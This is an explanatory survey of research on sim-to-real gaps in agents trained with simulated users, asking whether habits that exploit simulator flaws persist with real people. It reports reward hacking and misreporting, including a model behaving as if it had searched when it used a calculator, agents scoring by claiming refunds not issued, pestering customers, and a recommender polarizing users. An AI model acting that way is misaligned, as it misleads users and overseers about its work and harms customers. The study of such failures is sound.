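# Whether simulator-exploiting behaviors persist when agents meet real users and services

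## What is a simulator exploit, and what would it mean for one to persist?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps. It talks with a person, calls outside services such as a booking system, and uses the replies to decide what to do next. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. This takes a very large number of attempts, and real customers and live payment systems are too slow, too expensive and too easily harmed to use for most of them, so developers simulate users and tools instead. A simulated user is a program that plays the human side of the conversation. Most often it is a general language model instructed to act like a user (a role-playing simulator), and sometimes it is a model further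 trained on what real users wrote (a fine-tuned simulator). A simulated tool is code, or a language model, that answers the agent's calls in place of the real service.

A simulator exploit is a habit that an agent can pick up because it scores well, but that scores well only because the simulated users or services are flawed. For example, if a simulated customer never hangs up, the agent loses nothing by pestering them. If nobody checks whether a refund went through, the agent scores as well by reporting a refund as by issuing one. An exploit persists if the agent keeps doing it with people who do hang up and services that keep real accounts.

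Discussions of this question often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that a simulator is unrealistic, that training on it produced a given habit, and that the habit persists with real users and services. Training in an unrealistic simulator may even work better than training in the real environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models as simulated environments, describes a case in which reinforcement learning in a simulated environment led to better results on OfficeBench, a test of office tasks, than training in the real one. The likely reason is that the simulated responses were more consistent and easier to explore.

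### The training loop

In each round of training, the agent acts, the stand-in replies, the finished exchange receives a score, and the policy shifts towards what scored well. The policy is the rule that determines what the agent does next, here the language model's weights.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran a typical version, in which the assistant talks only to a simulated user and no real person reacts to what it does. The simulated user has a private goal, such as getting a text rewritten concisely, and the assistant sees only what the user types. After at most five rounds, two other language models that know the goal each grade the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average is the score. The assistant is trained on these scores with a common algorithm called GRPO. It attempts the same task several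 times, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

The stand-in therefore determines how the world responds. Suh and colleagues describe the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that turns a situation and an action into the next situation. Role-playing models reply predictably, which makes that rule nearly deterministic, whereas people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. The policy has no way to distinguish a true regularity from a simulator's mistake, so if simulated customers never leave, it can learn that just as it learns that orders have numbers.

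Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, sort simulator errors by whether they affect what the agent observes, which actions it has, how the environment changes (the transition) or how the agent is scored (the reward). Simulated users may write cleaner text than people do, a training set of tools may lack the confusing near-duplicates of a real one, a simulated service may never time out, and a score may ignore cost and delay. For exploits, the important distinction is between a wrong response and a wrong score. A simulated refund tool that always returns "success" is a transition error, while a judge that accepts the agent's claim of a refund without checking is a reward error. Some flaws are both. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of a simulated user that agrees with the agent's errors, so that the agent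 can end up optimizing for the simulator's approval instead of success at the task.

Training also tends to lead agents to the simulator's flaws. When an agent explores situations that a language-model simulator never learned about, the simulator's replies move away from those of any real environment. Li and colleagues call this "hallucination drift." If some of those replies earn the agent higher scores than it deserves, training reinforces the behavior that led to them.

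### Two scores for one policy

Write J_sim for a policy's expected score in simulation, that is, its average over many runs, and J_real for its expected score with real people and services. The scoring rule has to be the same in both places. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) defines the sim-to-real gap on that condition, and Liu and colleagues carry the definition over to language-model agents. In the notation here:

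gap = J_sim − J_real

A simulator exploit is a behavior that raises J_sim because of a flaw in the simulation but does not raise J_real, when comparing two policies that differ only in that behavior. The term is narrower than reward hacking, which covers any way of getting a high training score that the designers did not intend, including ways that involve no simulator.

A large difference between an agent's simulated and real scores is not enough to show that it exploits the simulator, and neither is a crude simulator. Robotics has faced this problem for decades and has useful terms for it. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is how much the simulator differs from the real world, from the performance gap, which is how differently the same policy scores in the two. It adds that an exact replica of the world is neither practical nor necessary, since a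 policy can be robust to the differences.

There is also a purely statistical reason to expect J_sim to overrate the policy that scores highest. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it the simulation optimization bias: an optimizer exploits a physics simulator's modeling errors for a "virtual" improvement, and the resulting behavior can damage the robot. They show that the bias appears even when the errors average out to zero. For example, if two policies are both truly worth 0.4, and the simulator independently rates each at either 0.3 or 0.5 with equal chance, the higher rating will average 0.45, because at least one policy is rated 0.5 three times out of four. Errors in simulated users probably do not average out to zero, because role-playing models tend to be cooperative, so the problem there should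 be worse than this argument alone implies.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent may ask a customer up to three times to buy something. The simulated customer accepts each request with probability 0.5 and never leaves. The real customer accepts the first request with probability 0.4. Each repeated request drives the real customer away with probability 0.5, and a customer who stays accepts with probability 0.1. A sale scores +1 and a lost customer scores −1.

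| Requests, at most | J_sim | Real sales | Real customers lost | J_real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 40% | 0% | 0.4 |
| Two | 0.75 | 43% | 30% | 0.13 |
| Three | 0.875 | 44.35% | 43.5% | 0.0085 |

In simulation, three requests all fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so they succeed 87.5% of the time. With real customers, 60% refuse the first request. The second request loses half of those (30% of all customers) and sells to a tenth of the rest (3%), which leaves 27%. The third loses another 13.5% and sells to 1.35%. Training in simulation would therefore lead the agent to make three requests, while the shop's owner would want it to make only one.

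The simulator in this example overestimates how often customers accept and wrongly assumes that they never leave. Only the second error matters much. Correcting only the acceptance rates still leaves three requests scoring higher than one in simulation (0.514 versus 0.4), so the agent still learns to pester customers. Correcting only the second error makes each repeated request lose more than it gains, so the agent learns to ask once. A general measure of realism could easily rate the acceptance correction as the bigger improvement.

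Whether the example counts as an exploit also depends on what the score measures. Real sales rise slightly with three requests, from 40% to 44.35%, so a company that recorded only sales would see a small success and no exploit. But each repeated request loses ten customers for every extra sale, so the habit does net harm if losing a customer costs more than a tenth of what a sale is worth. J_real has to include the things the owner cares about, and customers who quietly leave are easy to omit.

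### What can happen to the habit in deployment

An agent's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. The policy never receives J_real, so a learned behavior does not fade merely because it no longer earns reward. The outcome depends on whether the situation that triggers the behavior recurs in real use, and on what the behavior does there.

*The habit disappears because its trigger is absent.* Perhaps the agent learned to ask again only when the simulated customer declines with one stock phrase, and the real customers it meets never use that phrase. The disposition is still in the weights, so the habit could return if a new group of customers does use it.

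*The behavior persists without effect.* The agent learned to read every order number back twice because this made the simulated customer more agreeable. It still does this with real customers, who ignore the repetition.

*It persists and does harm,* as the three requests do in the table.

*The behavior spreads to new situations.* An agent that learned to keep negotiating after someone declines a purchase might also press people for a review, their phone number or consent to share their data, even though it practised none of these requests in training.

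The overall score, J_real, is the same whether a behavior has disappeared or persists harmlessly, so testing for persistence requires counting the behavior itself.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The most informative way to test whether training on a simulator produced a habit that survives with people is to train agents that differ only in their simulator and then let people use them. Suh and colleagues did this with 283 participants, who worked on writing tasks with two anonymous assistants side by side. The assistant trained with a role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained starting model, which is not a statistically significant gain. The assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the starting model and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator. The starting model, judges and algorithm were the same throughout,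 so the simulator is the obvious explanation for the difference, although luck could have played some part because there was only one training run per simulator. But these preferences don't show which habits the assistants had. The 50.6% result could mean that the assistant's simulator-specific habits never came up, that they made no difference, or that good and bad habits cancelled out. A study of this kind would also have to count a particular exploit in the transcripts to show that it persisted.

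Measurements on production traffic, meaning conversations with real users of a released system, show whether a behavior occurs with people and how often. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. One behavior they tracked is "calculator hacking", which they class as reward hacking. The model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Their automated graders found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4. They had forecast 1.7 for GPT-5.4 by replaying older conversations with the new model. The measured rate was about 21 times the forecast, which is a good reason to measure production traffic directly. These rates alone can't show which part of training caused the behavior, because successive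 models differ in many ways at once.

Cross-simulator tests, which pair an agent with a simulator it never met in training, give weaker evidence about whether an exploit persists with real users. They often give stronger evidence about what caused the behavior, because they are cheap enough to run with proper controls. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained one model twice against the same simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.2, changing only how random its replies were. The agent trained with the more predictable user reached higher training scores faster, and it kept its level when tested on that simulator. When GPT-4.1 played the user, however, that agent's score on retail tasks peaked around training step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply. The agent trained with the more varied user held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. This is the pattern an exploit should produce,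 but the curves do not show what the agent was doing, and GPT-4.1 is still a simulated user.

Such tests can err in both directions. In the experiments by Suh and colleagues, the role-play-trained assistant scored almost as high as the best assistant on its own simulator (88.5 against 88.7 out of 100) but much lower on the fine-tuned simulator (72.9 against 82.5), so the test did detect a problem. Yet 72.9 was still 12 points above the untrained model's score, and the human participants did not notice that improvement. One possible reason is that the test changed the simulated user but kept the same judges that were used in training. A small drop in score can also mislead. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), some agents trained with weak simulated users lost fewer points than others when a weak user replaced the strong one, but only because they had scored lower with the strong user to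 begin with.

Testing agents on more simulators helps detect exploits, but only up to a point. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that agents trained with its purpose-built simulator beat agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user under all nine user models that were new to them. This advantage is unlikely to come from a quirk of one test simulator, but it could come from a flaw that all nine share. A behavior that carries over to new simulated users can also still be harmful. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a recommender learned to polarize simulated users and then recommend content that matched the tastes it had created, and it did the same to simulated users it had not encountered before.

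A single case report, such as a transcript of a deployed agent making the same request three times, proves that the behavior can happen with a real customer. It seldom identifies the cause, because there is no second agent to compare with. The agent may have learned persistence from sales scripts in the text it first trained on, from human raters who liked confident answers, or from a simulated customer who never left. The shop may also have told it to overcome objections. The person who publishes the transcript usually has no access to the training records and cannot repeat the training. Reports also reach the public because they are striking, and they come without a count of the conversations in which the behavior did not occur. To show that the simulator caused the habit, somebody would have to retrain the agent with a simulated customer who can leave, change nothing else, and check whether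 the agent still makes the third request.

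## What happened when dialogue systems trained on statistical user simulators met people?

From about 2000 to 2020, the agents that researchers trained on simulated users were mostly dialogue systems that booked flights or found restaurants, over the telephone or in a chat window. A speech recognizer turned the caller's voice into text, and a language-understanding module reduced the text to a code such as inform(food=Chinese). A dialogue manager then chose the next move from a short list, such as asking for a price range, confirming it or naming a restaurant. Researchers usually trained only the dialogue manager with reinforcement learning.

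Dialogue policies trained on statistical user simulators often worked well with people. Researchers found simulator exploits, but mostly by testing policies on a different simulator from the one used in training. The failures they documented with real users came mainly from errors in speech and language understanding.

### How the simulated users worked

One of the earliest statistical simulators, a bigram model introduced in 1997, counted how often real users had given each reply to each system move and chose its replies in those proportions. Each reply depended only on the system's last move, so the simulated caller might ask for London and then for Paris.

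The agenda-based simulator, which became the standard tool, gave the caller a fixed purpose. Schatzmann and Young (2009), in *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model*, describe it in terms of a goal and a stack of things to say:

1. The program draws a random goal that the dialogue system never sees. The goal has constraints (a bar, in the center, serving beer) and requests (its name, address and phone number).
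2. It turns each constraint into an "inform" item and each request into a "request" item, and stacks them with a goodbye at the bottom.
3. To speak, it takes one or more items off the top. Two items might become "I'm looking for a bar that serves beer."
4. Each piece of information in the system's reply can put a new item on top. If the system offers a wine bar, the new item is a correction. If it asks for the area, the new item is the answer.
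5. The program deletes duplicates and any request that the system has already answered, and then speaks again.

The user's state is a pair (A, G), where A is the agenda and G = (C, R) holds the constraints and requests. The user says the top n items on the agenda stack with probability P(n | A, G), and any other utterance has probability zero. Developers could set these probabilities by hand or estimate them from recordings. Recordings don't show the caller's goal or agenda, so Schatzmann and Young used expectation-maximization, which alternates between inferring the hidden states and refitting the probabilities. In their trial with 36 people, the resulting policy beat a hand-written one on task completion and user satisfaction.

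Agenda-based simulators needed new rules for every task, which was impractical for tasks such as negotiation, and most produced codes rather than sentences. Data-driven simulators learned the caller's behavior from recordings. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on 1,609 dialogues between people and a restaurant system. At each turn, the network received the system's latest moves, any unanswered requests, anything the system had misunderstood and the caller's constraints. It then generated a sentence word by word, using sampling so that the same situation could produce different replies. A separate component sampled the caller's goal and changed it when the system reported that no restaurant matched.

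### Training on different simulators and testing with people

Kreyssig and colleagues trained five policies on their neural simulator and five on an agenda-based one, with the same learning algorithm and 4,000 simulated dialogues each. A completed task earned 20 points, and each turn subtracted one. They then tested every policy on both simulators.

The agenda-trained policies succeeded in 99.5% of dialogues on their own simulator and 45.5% on the neural one. The neural-trained policies succeeded in 96.6% on their own simulator and 94.0% on the agenda-based one. The agenda-trained policies did almost as well as the neural-trained ones with people. Paid callers held 250 dialogues with each of four selected policies and reported success in 91.8% and 93.4% of dialogues with the neural-trained pair, and 90.0% and 88.5% with the agenda-trained pair. The pooled rates are 92.6% and 89.3%, a difference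 that falls just short of conventional statistical significance if the dialogues are treated as independent (p ≈ 0.065).

So the neural simulator was a much harder test of the agenda-trained policies than people were. This may be partly because every task given to people had a matching restaurant, while some of the simulated callers' tasks had none.

The study also found a probable exploit. As training on the neural simulator went from 1,000 to 4,000 dialogues, average success on that simulator rose from 95.4% to 96.6%, while success on the agenda-based simulator fell from 97.3% to 94.0%. The fall occurred in all five training runs. Kreyssig and colleagues suggest that the policies may have learned to exploit shortcomings of the neural simulator. They don't identify the behavior, and it can't have lowered success with callers by much. The policy that did best with callers had stopped training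 at 1,000 dialogues, but it led its longer-trained counterpart by only 1.6 points, a difference well within chance.

*How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019) compared six simulators on restaurant search. Three chose the user's next move from an agenda, and three learned it from recorded dialogues. Each produced sentences from templates, by retrieving real users' sentences, or by generating text with a neural network. Ten volunteers rated conversations between each simulator and a rule-based system. The researchers then trained one dialogue system per simulator and had 100 paid workers talk to each.

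| Simulator used in training | Volunteers' rating of the simulator | Success on that simulator | Average success on all six | Problem solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 4.50 | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Agenda, retrieval | 3.74 | 92.5% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Agenda, generation | 3.36 | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 4.74 | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
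| Learned, retrieval | 4.01 | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Learned, end to end | 2.64 | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

The last column counts a partly solved problem as half, and its margins of error are 5 to 7 points.

The simulators' quality scores were poor predictors of success with people. The simulator that volunteers rated highest produced the second-worst system. Calculated from the table, the correlation between the volunteers' rating and success with people is about 0.4, but it is positive only because of the end-to-end simulator, which was rated poorly and produced a system that did poorly with people. Among the other five, the correlation is about −0.9. Five simulators are too few to establish that better-rated simulators train worse systems, but these results don't support choosing a simulator because its conversations read well. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language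 model built from the simulated callers' sentences predicts those of real users, was no better a predictor. The agenda simulators with the worst and the best perplexity produced the two most successful systems.

Success on the training simulator also predicted success with people poorly. Four of the six systems scored between 96% and 99% on their training simulator but between 78% and 91% with people. Average success across all six simulators was a much better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.86, or 0.80 without the end-to-end system. But it exaggerated the differences between systems, as in the earlier study. The two better systems trained on learned simulators succeeded in only 23% to 36% of dialogues with agenda-based simulators, yet people reported that these systems solved about 80% of their problems. These results suggest that cross-simulator tests are more useful for ranking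 systems than for predicting how often they will fail.

Shi, Qian and colleagues traced the learned simulators' weakness to gaps in their behavior. The agenda-based simulators had an explicit rule for asking whether anything else was available. The learned simulators mostly followed the common paths in the recordings, so they gave systems less practice with that question. Handling the question badly wasn't an exploit, because the systems gained nothing from it in simulation.

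### Which failures were exploits?

Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) give the clearest descriptions of exploits from this period, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. They fitted three user models to 697 recorded travel-booking dialogues: the bigram model, a version with more conversational structure (Levin's) and one that added a goal and memory (Pietquin's). They then trained a flight-booking policy on each model. The system had to obtain and confirm an origin, a destination, a date and a time.

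Each policy outscored the hand-written systems when tested on the user model it was trained on. The bigram-trained policy scored 129.9 points, against 108.2 for the best hand-written system, but its score dropped to 62.9 on Pietquin's model. It had learned a behavior that closely fits the definition of a simulator exploit. It would mention a detail it had already heard ("a flight to London") without asking anything, and then wait. The bigram model usually produced some reply, but the other two models often stayed silent, as a person might, so the policy repeatedly wasted turns.

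All three learned policies also opened by asking for all four details at once. On average they asked for more than 90% of the missing details at a time, while the hand-written systems asked for 24% to 43%. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real callers to be misheard and to hang up more often, and they blamed the policies' habit on user models that were too cooperative. Cross-testing couldn't catch the habit because all three user models shared this flaw.

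They also checked whether recorded dialogues with real callers had gone better when they resembled a learned policy. The correlations were weak, between 0.16 and 0.28. This check was also inconclusive, because no recorded system had asked so many questions at once. There was no live trial, so nobody learned whether callers would have tolerated it.

An online shop provided the live test that the flight-booking study lacked. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual-Taobao*, built a simulated version of the Chinese retail site Taobao from about 400 million records of customers searching, buying, turning the page or leaving. They trained a search policy on it whose action was a list of numbers determining how the site ranked its goods. Powerful learning algorithms did well in the simulated shop and badly in the real one, apparently because they chose actions unlike those in the historical data,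 where the simulator was unreliable. The remedy was to reduce the reward for unusually large actions:

r′ = r / (1 + ρ · max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

Here r is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise, ‖a‖ is the size of the action, μ is the size beyond which the penalty starts, and ρ sets its strength. Most historical actions were small, so the penalty kept the policy close to situations the simulator had data for.

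The team deployed two policies on the real site, one trained with the penalty and one without, and the one trained with the penalty consistently sold more. This is the best evidence from the period that a habit learned from a simulator's errors persisted with real customers and hurt sales. The two policies differed only in the penalty, and the penalty targeted a specific behavior. The evidence isn't conclusive, because such a penalty could also help by making training steadier.

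With the penalty, the simulator-trained policy also beat two policies learned directly from the historical data. Customers bought something on 10.1% of the result pages it produced, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for the other two. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later criticized Virtual Taobao because the search engine's actions had no effect on the customer's next round. If that is right, the policy could not have learned from the simulator to wear customers down gradually, so this success provides little evidence about such tactics.

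Several other large drops in performance did not come from exploits that stopped working. Dhingra, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access*, trained agents to identify a film from a user's partial memories of it. One agent learned its policy by reinforcement learning but used hand-written language understanding, and it succeeded 80% of the time with the simulated user and 74% with people. Another learned both parts together and had the best simulated score, 83%, but did worse with people and took longer. The simulated user's language contained only 3,078 distinct short word sequences, and this agent failed when people used others because it couldn't interpret them.

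In one transcript from the same study, the agent with hand-written language understanding asked a person for a film's critic rating three times in a row. The person answered 7.6, then 7.9, then 7.7, and after each answer the correct film fell further down the agent's list, from 7th place to below 40th. Dhingra and colleagues note that agents could change their final results by asking for the same detail again, so repetition may have improved results in simulation. But the hand-written policy could also repeat questions, and the study doesn't count how often either one did so with people. The transcript shows that repetition could hurt results, but doesn't establish whether the agent learned to do this from the simulator.

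Success rates can fall sharply when systems move from a simulator to people, even if no policy was trained on the simulator. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested 16 travel-information systems on an agenda-based simulator, then hired 100 people to talk to each of five. The best system, which used a hand-written dialogue policy, fell from 80.9% success to 62%. Another fell from 40.4% to 14%. The policies in the human trial were either hand-written or learned from recorded dialogues, so they could not have learned the simulator's weaknesses. Takanobu and colleagues attribute the drops to the variety of human language, and say that neither the systems nor the simulator had enough exposure to it.

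The simulator identified the best of the five systems but ranked the others badly. The system that came last in simulation, with 27.8%, came second with people, with 27%. The study still recommends simulated evaluation for early development, which seems reasonable for discarding very weak designs but risky for choosing between similar ones.

### Learning from callers instead

One way to test whether simulators were the main obstacle is to train a policy directly on people and see whether it does clearly better. Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011) did this in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, using a telephone guide to restaurants and bars in Cambridge. Their system started with random behavior and learned from paid callers, who pressed 1 or 0 at the end to say whether the call had succeeded. After 680 calls, its success rate was statistically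 indistinguishable from that of a policy trained on a simulator. The researchers attributed the lack of improvement to their simulator, which had taken several person-years to build and probably already matched real callers closely.

People were also unreliable judges of success. Callers reported success in 68% of the calls where the simulator-trained policy had not completed the assigned task, compared with 26% of such calls with the random policy. Apparently callers noticed failure much less easily when the system sounded competent than when it behaved senselessly. This is a reason for caution about the success rates in the two simulator comparisons above, which also relied on people's own judgment.

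It also affected learning. When the experiment continued to 2,960 calls, success rates kept fluctuating, and after about 1,500 calls the callers' ratings diverged from actual task completion. Gašić and colleagues then retrained the policy on 1,952 recorded calls, and separately on the 1,362 of them in which the rating matched the outcome. The policy trained on the smaller set performed better in simulation. A later system, described in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016), learned a model of dialogue success instead of relying on each rating. After 850 training dialogues, it did significantly better with people than a system trained on the raw ratings.

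Many researchers therefore saw simulation as a way to get a usable system that could then learn from people. Dhingra and colleagues proposed releasing their simulator-trained agent first and using its conversations to train the more flexible agent that had failed on unfamiliar language. The Virtual Taobao team hoped a simulator-trained policy would at least be a good starting point for cheaper tuning on the live site. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) acknowledges that training with people can produce better policies, but describes simulation as much more cost-effective when a system changes repeatedly before release.

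In the 2020s, large language models took over as both the agent and the simulated user. They handle varied wording far better than the systems above, which removes much of the language-understanding problem, but they also give a policy many more ways to exploit a simulator. The dialogue manager in the Cambridge experiment had eleven basic moves, none of which let it flatter a caller or invent a booking. Most of these earlier studies also measured simulated success by checking the outcome against the caller's hidden goal, so a policy couldn't raise its score merely by sounding convincing.

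## How far do language-model users differ from people, as speakers and as judges?

In the studies below, people and simulated users talk to the same agent, or to agents that nobody trained for the comparison. The results can therefore show where a simulator exploit could arise, but not that any agent learned one.

A simulated user can err as a speaker, which affects how the conversation goes. Often the same model or another one then judges the agent, and errors in that judgment affect the score. An agent can exploit these two kinds of error in different ways, and a simulator can be good at one role and poor at the other.

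### 451 people and 31 simulators on the same tasks

The fullest comparison uses tau-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents. The agent talks with a customer about an airline booking or retail order and changes records in a database, following the company's rules. Normally a language model plays the customer from written instructions. An automatic check then passes or fails the run, mainly by comparing the database with the expected result.

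Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 of these tasks, with three conversations per task. They also had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. To summarize the differences, they built the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four of the scores describe behavior:

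- *Communication style* covers how long and how polite the customer's messages are, and how much their length varies.
- *Information pattern* covers how many order numbers, email addresses and similar details each message contains, and how much the customer says in the first two messages.
- *Clarification* covers expressions of doubt and certainty, questions, and objections such as "are you sure?"
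- *Error reaction* covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

Each of these scores averages several measurements. If a measurement has the value M for the simulator and H for people, the overlap is

overlap = 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns contained a polite expression, compared with 15.3% of people's turns. The overlap is 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. Equal values give 100. The formula ignores the direction of the difference, so a simulator scores 50 whether it is polite three times as often as people or a third as often.

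The fifth score measures calibration, which here means whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |s_b − h_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, and s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. An error of 0.10 means that the two success rates differ by 10 points on average, and contributes a score of 90 to the index. The sixth score measures how closely a model's answers to a survey about the conversation match the answers of the people who took part.

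The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of participants with one another. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older and weaker GPT-4o at 71.2.

The index doesn't measure how exploitable a simulator is. It measures how often the customer uses a dash, for example, which GPT-5-mini did in 59% of its turns on a subset of the tasks, against 1.7% for people. It's hard to see how an agent could exploit that difference. The index doesn't record whether the customer gives up and leaves, although the simulator's flaw in this behavior mattered most in the worked example of the pushy shop agent.

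### Polite, thorough and patient customers

Simulators differed most from people in communication style. The best of the 31 simulators scored 60.8 on it, compared with 87.4 for people. People wrote 29.0% of their turns in three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. Asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer gave only those, had to try again after an error, and later couldn't say which order it was, so the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the same request in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

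An agent trained only with the second kind of customer would get little practice at finding out what somebody wants. This gap in its training would become an exploit if the agent learned to save time by skipping its checks, which seem unnecessary when a simulated customer volunteers everything.

Reactions to mistakes are a more obvious thing to exploit, because an agent loses little from an error if the customer adapts to it. In an airline task, a person whose agent had opened the wrong booking became curt and repeated that the reservation was wrong. When the agent told GPT-4o that a booking didn't match the trip it had described, GPT-4o apologized and asked the agent to add three bags to that booking anyway. Overall, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns and people in 8.4%, while people used more accusing language. These figures come from matching words and phrases in all of the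 customer's turns, so they don't measure how customers respond to a particular mistake.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) comes closer to testing such responses. It compares what people wrote next in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, with what a simulator writes at the same point. It measures whether users object more when the assistant challenges their stated opinion than when it endorses it. The main GPT simulator changed its behavior much less than people did, and tended to repeat its request instead. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like people.

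The main simulator's objections depended much more than people's did on whether the assistant was factually wrong. It even corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Telling it to limit its knowledge restored some of the human pattern, but showing it examples of real users did not. This flaw might discourage flattery in training rather than make the simulator easier to exploit, because an agent would lose little by disagreeing with such a user and could be caught endorsing a falsehood.

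Simulated users also plan differently from people. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares 2,124 conversations from 146 people with 1,856 from simulated users, all about planning trips, meals, gifts or how to learn a new skill. People more often worked things out step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two groups differed on seven of ten dimensions, including how they gave feedback and how well they noticed false statements by the assistant. They were similar in whether they explored one topic in depth or several at once, and in how useful the conversations were. Some of the differences may come from the assistants, because people talked to randomly chosen GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models while simulated users talked only to GPT models.

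None of these results covers a customer's most powerful response, leaving. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated user in tau-bench ends the conversation only when its goal has been met. It can't decide that it no longer wants the purchase. The participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues couldn't leave naturally either, because they were paid to pursue an assigned goal and typed a stop command when they thought the task was over. A real owner of the air purifier might have given up and kept it. Simulators therefore probably differ from real customers more on this point than any study with role-playing participants can show.

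### What the differences do to success rates

GPT-5.2 passed the automatic check in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable ones. Zhou and colleagues say simulators put the agent in an "easy mode."

The four models in the study that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate users or human behavior had the opposite effect, and agents succeeded less often with them than with people. The success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent failed because the simulated customer was realistically difficult or because the customer garbled the task. Li and colleagues favor the first explanation for an earlier result, in which assistants did much worse with fine-tuned simulators trained on real conversations. They say that the realistic users exposed weaknesses that cooperative ones had hidden. But UserLM-8B,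 a simulator of this kind, scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, lower than most of the role-playing simulators, and it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues think the fine-tuned models lowered success because they struggled to follow complicated instructions.

Average success rates can also hide errors in both directions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on tau-bench's retail tasks. Changing only the model that played the customer moved GPT-4o's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then selected 18 tasks on which success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. They had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer on these tasks.

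The agent's average success rate with participants in the United States was 45.2%, not far below the simulated figure. But with people it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. Chance probably explains part of the gap on the tasks it had always failed, because the simulated rates came from five runs per task, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time. There were also only three tasks at each level of simulated success.

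The differences between groups of people are harder to dismiss, because Seshadri and colleagues compared every group with the same simulated results. Success averaged 50.6% for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was wider among participants aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, but only 22 of them were Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between countries were not significant.

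The same simulator was about right on average for one group and more than ten points too optimistic for another. A habit learned in simulation could likewise be harmless with customers who write like the simulator but harmful with others. Averaging J_real over all customers would hide this difference.

The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of those with people, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. People misread the task, left things out or followed only part of the instructions. Developers who study only simulated failures would see many wrong tool calls but too few misunderstandings by users.

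These comparisons have several limits. Zhou and colleagues recruited participants only in the United States, and 89% gave English as their main language. Three conversations per task are enough for overall averages but not for conclusions about single tasks. Zhou's team repeated the simulated part with a different agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and five of the simulators. The ranking stayed mostly the same, but no people talked to that agent. Tau-bench also has known faults in its tasks and automatic check. These affect simulators and people alike, so they cast more doubt on a figure such as 63.6% than on the difference between 63.6% and 77.8%.

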